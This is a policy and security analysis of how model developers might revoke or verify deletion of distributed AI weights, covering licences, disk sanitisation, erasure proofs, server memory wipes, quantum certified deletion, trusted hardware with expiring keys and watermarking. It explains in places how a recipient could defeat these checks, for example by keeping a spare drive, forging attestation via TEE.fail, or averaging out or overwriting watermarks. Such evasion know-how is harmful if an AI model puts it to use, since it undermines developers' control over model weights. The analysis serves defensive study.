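A participant's genome will still be sensitive in 20 years, but a model can lose its importance much sooner. In 2023, LLaMA outperformed OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in one set of tests. Today anyone can legally download much better models, including Gemma 4, so a leftover copy of LLaMA hardly matters.

Whether a dangerous model ages in the same way depends on what other developers publish. After consulting outside experts, Google DeepMind concluded in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) that releasing AlphaFold 3 wouldn't materially increase risk compared with other readily available tools. If the company's own assessment is right, a retained copy is mainly a commercial problem for Google. But a copy of a biological model with no public equivalent could stay dangerous for many years if every developer held back such models,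 because a method for making a pathogen still works after newer models appear.

### Lawsuits as a deterrent

As far as the law allows, the AlphaGenome terms let Google sue over a breach up to two years after it discovered the facts, or should have, even if the usual legal deadline has passed. Google can also ask a court for an order against a breach without proving that the breach caused it any loss. A university that kept the weights after termination and published a paper using them five years later would therefore run a real risk of legal action.

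The university may not know about that risk. NIH requires the signature of an official who can commit the institution, whereas Google asks users to confirm that they have authority, "explicitly or implicitly", to accept the terms for their organisation. A postdoc could do this without anyone in the university's legal office reading the terms, and the risk can't deter people who don't know about it. It also does little to deter people who download a leaked copy anonymously, since the developer doesn't know whom to sue.

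### What researchers need the file for

Withholding weights would avoid having to recall them, but would also prevent useful research. Meta said it shared LLaMA with researchers to help evaluate such models, and AlphaFold 3's critics wanted to check a published result.

Many scientists only need a model's predictions. Google Cloud's *AlphaFold 3* guide describes a version for companies that runs on Google's cloud. Companies send it descriptions of molecules and get back predicted structures and confidence scores. They can also get embeddings, the model's internal numerical summaries of a molecule. Google should be able to shut off a drug company's access at once, whereas it has to ask a university to delete its copy of the weights. Google chose this arrangement for commercial customers, but it would also suit a model that was too dangerous to hand out.

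Researchers who want to retrain a model or examine its weights need more than this. A developer could let them work on its own computers, as UK Biobank does with its data, and block them from taking the weights away. But they would then need the developer's continued permission to work, which is awkward if they are looking for faults in its model.

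## What technical methods can prove about erased weights

The licences in the previous section leave deletion to the recipient, but a developer could ask for technical proof. Several methods can show that a particular disk or chip no longer holds a file, if certain assumptions are true. Others are meant to make any leftover copy useless or traceable.

### Wiping a disk

The usual American reference on sanitisation, which means making the data on a storage device unrecoverable, is NIST Special Publication 800-88. Its second revision, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), replaced a version from 2014. The public draft of the second revision, released two months before the final version, describes three levels of sanitisation. Clearing a device means overwriting every location that a user can reach, which prevents recovery with ordinary software. Purging makes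 recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory but may leave the device usable. Destroying the device, for example by melting or burning it, also makes it unusable.

Clearing can fail on solid-state drives and memory sticks, which store data in flash memory. These devices move data around to spread the wear, and they have spare cells that the user can't reach. The draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage, of which the user can reach 900 GB. The other 124 GB could hold three copies of a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 35 GB. Many drives have built-in commands that also reach the spare cells, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly.

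UK Biobank's deletion guide suggests shredding, demagnetising or burning removable media. The draft warns against relying on demagnetising alone for flash memory, such as memory sticks. It also advises against shredding for all but the least sensitive data, because storage is becoming denser and harder to break up.

The draft's preferred method is to wipe the whole device, because parts of a file may lie outside the area that someone wipes, and the built-in commands generally can't target one file. This is another problem for universities, which often keep a model on a server that other groups are using and are unlikely to wipe that server to remove one model.

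The draft includes a sample certificate with the device's serial number, the method and tool, and the name of the person who checked the result. That person mainly confirms that the tool finished without errors. Under the draft, detailed sampling of the disk is unnecessary unless the organisation requires it. The draft also assumes that the organisation already knows where its information is. If the organisation has lost track of some devices, its records "will only show that specific media was sanitized", according to the draft.

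### Destroying the encryption key

A quicker method is to encrypt the file and later destroy the key, which NIST calls cryptographic erase. The encrypted file stays on the disk, but nobody can read it. Destroying the key usually takes a fraction of a second, and it may be the only way to purge cloud storage, because customers can't access the physical disks.

Cryptographic erase works only if the data were encrypted before they reached the disk and every copy of the key is gone, including backups. Turning on encryption later can leave older, unencrypted fragments behind, so the draft advises against relying on the method in that case. NIST (2025) lists further guidance on keys among the changes in the final revision, including when an organisation may use keys managed outside the device.

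Model weights have to be decrypted before an ordinary AI chip can use them. Anyone with full control of the machine can then save the decrypted weights to another disk, where they stay readable after the key is destroyed. Destroying the key, known as cryptographic erase, is therefore poor evidence that a laboratory has no usable copy if it has run the model, though it is good evidence that the weights can't be recovered from a backup tape that only ever held the encrypted version.

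### Filling a device with random data

A proof of secure erasure tests the device directly, so the developer doesn't have to trust a wipe log. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed the method in 2010 for cheap wireless sensors that might contain malware. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The verifier, the party that wants proof, generates n random bits, where n is the size of the device's entire writable memory.
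2. The device receives the random bits and writes them over everything it holds.
3. The device sends all the bits back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.

Random data can't be compressed. A device with n bits of storage that secretly keeps b bits of the old file has room for only n − b bits of the new data, so it has to guess the other b bits. The chance of guessing them all correctly is 2⁻ᵇ, or less than one in 10³⁰ for a device that keeps 100 bits.

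Sending everything back takes a long time, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version in which the device replies with only a short checksum. The checksum depends on a secret key, which is the last part of the random data, so the device has to store everything else before it can start calculating. With an ordinary checksum, the device could do the calculation as the data arrived and never store them.

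The device can save more time by calculating the checksum over a random sample of blocks, which the verifier chooses only after the data have arrived. In one of Perito and Tsudik's examples, a device has failed to store 1% of the blocks and the verifier checks 512 of them. They give the chance of catching it as 99.94%, but their formula gives about 99.4%. A sample can still be enough for model weights. The 35 GB model would take up about 0.9% of a 4 TB drive, so checking 1,600 random blocks would leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing it.

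The test sensor had 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending it the random data took about a minute, and the checksum took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the method. Filling a 4 TB drive at 1 GB per second would take about 67 minutes, and reading it back at the same speed would take just as long. A verifier with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection to the drive would need almost nine hours to send the data.

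The proof covers only the drive being tested. A recipient could copy the weights to a second drive, unplug it, and then honestly pass the test on the first.

Perito and Tsudik assume that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has altered its hardware, and that it gets no help from another machine during the test. These assumptions are reasonable for a sensor that belongs to the verifier and may have caught a virus, but much less so for a university or company that owns the computer and may want to keep the file. It could install a larger drive than it declared, or have another computer store the random data and supply the answers. An inspector in the room could check the drive's label and unplug the network cable, but the developer would then be relying on an inspection as well as a proof.

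### Faster proofs, and tests on AI servers

Later protocols are designed to send less data or to prevent the device from getting help from another computer. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compares seven of them on three small microcontrollers. Several protocols send a short random seed, from which the device calculates the data that will fill its memory. The newest ones time the device's answers to a series of questions, because fetching an answer from a distant computer would take too long.

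The table shows four of the protocols and the times Gil-Pons and colleagues measured for 8 kilobytes on the most capable of the three devices. The third column applies each protocol's guarantee to a 4 TB drive, assuming the same share would hold at that size.

| Protocol | Share of memory it is meant to erase | What could remain on a 4 TB drive | Prevents outside help | Time for 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
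| Perito and Tsudik, 2010 | All | Nothing | No | 23.2 seconds |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011 | All | Nothing | No | 1.9 seconds |
| Karvelas and Kiayias, 2014 | 1/32 | 3.9 TB | No | 1.3 seconds |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2024 (the fastest of three versions) | 90% | 400 GB | Yes | 7.2 seconds |

A 90% guarantee may be enough for removing malware from a sensor, but the 400 GB it leaves uncovered here could hold two full copies of a 140 GB model. The 2024 protocols could cover 99%, but the verifier would have to ask hundreds of timed questions instead of 71. The second protocol in the table is fast here because the memory is only 8 kilobytes. Its running time grows with the square of the memory size, so it would be far too slow for a large drive.

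These protocols show that the device has no room left for the file in the memory the verifier tested. They are not designed to stop a forensic laboratory from recovering traces of the overwritten data. NIST's purge standard covers laboratory recovery, so a developer worried about it would need both a protocol and a purge.

Work on AI servers is recent. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey from the engineering firm Amodo Design, reports experiments with Nvidia H200 chips and estimates for the larger GB200 system. The team used the 2024 approach, in which the server fills its memory with values calculated from a seed, each depending on many earlier ones. The verifier then requests values from random locations and rejects late answers.

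A server that had deleted a stored value to make room for weights would miss the time limit, because recalculating the value takes too long. The team's processor could calculate about 41 million values a second, or about 41,000 in one millisecond. For a one-millisecond limit, the team therefore chose a design in which recreating any stored value takes at least 65,536 calculations.

Wiping the working memory of one GB200 tray (one server in a rack) would take an estimated 43 minutes. Wiping its 15 TB of disk storage as well could take more than 24 hours, because drives slow down sharply during long writes. The team's 1 TB drive was advertised at 4,000 MB per second but averaged about 160, and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that rate, a 4 TB drive would take more than six hours rather than 67 minutes.

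The operator also has to wipe everything in the system at the same time, or it could move the weights to a disk that the verifier had already tested. Network switches have memory too, and the team hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it. Some memory has to hold the program that does the wiping, and samdorey expects to get this below 1 GiB. That is too small for most copies of a large model, but it could easily hold the key to an encrypted copy somewhere else.

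This research is meant for agreements to limit AI development, including those between states that don't trust each other. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* treats two hostile states, one operating the data centre and the other checking it, as its hardest case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, describes a system in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* that gets most of its evidence from devices that record traffic on the data centre's network cables. Checks on memory are an optional addition.

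Memory wipes are more useful here than they would be at a university. If inspectors have monitored every cable since the weights arrived, a copy can't have left over the network without leaving a record, and a wipe can erase the copies still in the building. Someone would still have to make sure that nobody had carried a drive out.

### Why messages can't rule out another copy

Suppose a developer designs a perfect deletion protocol. The developer can use any cryptography, ask the recipient any questions and time each answer. A recipient who has deleted the weights must be able to pass, or the protocol would be useless.

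Now suppose another recipient copies the weights to a spare drive a week before the protocol starts and puts the drive in a drawer. This recipient then follows the instructions exactly and deletes the weights from the computer. The two recipients' computers now contain the same files and run the same program, so they send the same answers at the same speed. Any test that accepts the honest recipient must accept the dishonest one equally often.

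Better cryptography doesn't help detect a copy, because reading an ordinary file doesn't change it. Copying the weights leaves no trace on the computer that the verifier can rely on finding, and the protocol doesn't involve the drive that holds the copy. To tell a recipient who kept a copy from one who didn't, the developer needs evidence from outside the protocol, such as a search of the building or a complete record of what happened to the weights after they arrived.

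For this reason, proposals for international agreements focus on controlling computing hardware and the sites where weights are kept. United Nations (2025) contrasts data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, with computing hardware, which is physical and easier to control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to monitor every use of a model and concludes that the most promising approach is to keep its weights at a small number of monitored sites. Security at those sites would have to withstand insiders, including the developer. This approach works only if it begins before anyone distributes the weights.

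### Certified deletion with quantum states

Quantum physics offers a way around the argument, because measuring a quantum system generally changes it and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state exactly. Broadbent and Islam used both properties in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020) to let a recipient prove that they had destroyed an encrypted message.

The sender stores random bits in qubits, such as single particles of light. For each qubit, the sender secretly chooses one of two ways to store the bit. Measuring the qubit in the matching way reveals the bit, while measuring it in the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit. The bits stored in the first way hide the message, and those stored in the second way serve as traps.

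To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit in the second way and sends the results to the sender, who checks the traps. These measurements destroy the bits that hid the message, so the recipient can't read it even after later learning the decryption key. A recipient who instead measured every qubit in the first way to keep the message would have to guess the traps' values, and the chance of guessing 100 of them correctly is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The scheme also mixes the hidden bits together, so secretly keeping a few of them doesn't help the recipient read the message.

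The sender therefore has proof that no readable copy exists anywhere, which is impossible with ordinary bits. But this only works if the recipient deletes the message before decrypting it. To use a model, the recipient must decrypt it into ordinary numbers on a chip, and can then copy those numbers like any other file.

The scheme would also need at least one qubit for each bit of the message. A 140 GB model contains 1.12 trillion bits, far more than any quantum memory can store. A developer could avoid this by encrypting the weights normally and using the quantum scheme only for a 256-bit key, but the recipient would still have to read the key to run the model. At best, the scheme might suit weights that someone holds in reserve and returns without decrypting.

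In *Secure Software Leasing* (2021), Ananth and La Placa studied programs stored as quantum states, which a user could run and then provably return. They showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, this can't work for programs in general, but they found a method for a narrow class of them. Today's AI models couldn't use this method because they run on ordinary chips, which can't store quantum states.

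### Hosted access that the developer can switch off

A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let researchers send questions or use a controlled workspace there. It can then end access by closing an account, as UK Biobank did when it shut its platform.

The developer still has to stop researchers from taking the weights out of a workspace, and the size of the file helps. If a workspace allowed each project to export 1 GB a day, smuggling out a 140 GB model would take 140 days, or 35 days for the compressed version. Most results are much smaller than 1 GB, so the developer could set the limit far lower. The limit does little to stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers, because text takes up very little space.

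Hosting also makes the host a target for thieves. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centres that run models while protecting them from the most capable states. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND thinks developers could build such centres now with proven technology. These centres would be excessive for most academic models, but might be appropriate for one that could help someone make a pathogen.

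Hosting limits how researchers can retrain or examine a model. It can also stop them from repeating an old experiment, because the host may replace the model with a newer version. The host may also be able to read their questions. A genetics laboratory may not be able to use the model at all, since NIH prohibits researchers from putting controlled data into public AI tools.

An outside body, such as a national laboratory, could decide who gets into a workspace, so researchers wouldn't need the developer's permission. Someone would have to pay for the computers, and researchers would still lose everything inside the workspace when their access ended, unless the host let them export their own work first.

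### Weights that need a lapsing key

Another approach gives the recipient an encrypted file that only approved hardware can use. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that is designed to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. The process usually has four steps:

1. The developer sends the encrypted weights without the key.
2. The recipient's hardware produces a signed report of the software it is running. This is remote attestation.
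3. The developer checks the signature and the software, then sends the key to the protected part of the processor.
4. The software decrypts the weights there, and discards both the key and the decrypted weights when the permission lapses, unless the developer renews it.

The developer revokes permission by no longer renewing the key. The recipient may still have copies of the encrypted file, including forgotten backups, but none of them will run once the key expires. If each key lasts a day, the recipient could keep using the model for up to 24 hours after the developer's decision. A shorter period would reduce this delay, but a brief network failure could then interrupt an experiment.

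The scheme works only if the approved software never writes the decrypted weights to a disk and has a clock that the owner can't turn back. Researchers can run only approved programs inside the protected area, because a program that can read the weights can also export them. Researchers who want to study the weights therefore lose much of the advantage of having the file.

The loss of speed seems modest. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that the protection slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7%. Large models need many chips, and the connections between chips also need protection. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, is the first system to extend this protection across a whole rack of 72 AI chips. A university with older machines would have to buy or rent new hardware.

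The security is the weaker part, because researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments. In October 2025, an academic team published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD servers. With such a key, an attacker can forge the signed report and receive the decryption key on an unprotected machine. The attack requires physical access, which chip makers commonly exclude from their security guarantees. Cloud customers may accept that exclusion because the provider guards the building, but a developer sending weights to a university can't, since the recipient has the server in its own machine room.

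States are an even harder case. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes using trusted execution environments to check that the model being tested is the one a developer trains or deploys, but warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes future chips with built-in controls, which could require a current licence for large computations and encrypt any weights that leave the chip. According to the report, several technical problems remain.

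A key that expires is much better than a licence that relies on the user to delete the weights, because it makes forgotten copies unusable and stops anyone who lacks the skill or motive to attack the hardware. But anyone who succeeds in extracting the weights even once has an ordinary file that never expires, and the developer may not find out.

### A different fingerprint for each recipient

A developer can also change the weights slightly before sending them, using a different pattern for each recipient. If a copy leaks, the developer can tell from the pattern whose copy it was. Google's identifiers in AlphaFold 3 files serve the same purpose, but a label attached to a file is easier to remove than a pattern spread across the weights.

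Uchida and colleagues, in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), described one of the first methods. The developer generates a secret table of random numbers X, with one row for each bit of the fingerprint. To read bit j from the weights w, the developer calculates

s_j = Σᵢ X_ji wᵢ

and records a 1 if the sum is positive and a 0 if it is negative. To write the fingerprint, the developer trains the model a little further with a penalty that pushes each sum towards the right sign. The changes to individual weights are tiny, so the model works about as well as before.

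Damaging some of the weights often leaves the signs of the sums unchanged. When Uchida and colleagues tested image recognition networks, the whole fingerprint survived both further training on new data and the removal of 65% of the parameters. Storing each weight with fewer bits should do limited harm too, since many of the rounding errors cancel out in the sums.

A damaged fingerprint can still identify the recipient whose copy leaked. Suppose 200 recipients have random 64-bit fingerprints, and a leaked model matches one of them in 56 of the 64 bits. If an unmarked model's bits behave like coin tosses, the chance that it would match any of the 200 at least that closely is about one in 18 million.

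This method requires a copy of the leaked weights. If someone is running the model behind a website, the developer can only send it prompts. Xu and colleagues, in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), trained models to answer a secret prompt in a particular way. They tested this on 11 language models and reported that the fingerprint persisted through fine-tuning. A developer could give each recipient's copy a different prompt and answer, then try all of the prompts on a suspicious service.

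These results mostly concern people who change a model for ordinary reasons, and someone who is trying to remove the fingerprint is more likely to succeed. Wang and Kerschbaum, in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), showed that Uchida's method changes the statistical spread of the weights enough for an attacker to detect the fingerprint and overwrite it. Two recipients could also compare their files and average out the differences. Chen and colleagues addressed this in *DeepMarks* (2019) with codes that can still identify members of a group who combine their copies. If an attacker trains a new model to imitate the old one, the new weights probably won't contain the fingerprint at all.

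Like UK Biobank's participant codes, a fingerprint shows whose copy leaked, but it doesn't identify who leaked it or recover the file. A recipient who knows about the fingerprint has a reason to protect the file and not share it. They have much less reason to delete a copy that stays on a private disk, because the developer can't check for a fingerprint in a copy it can't examine.
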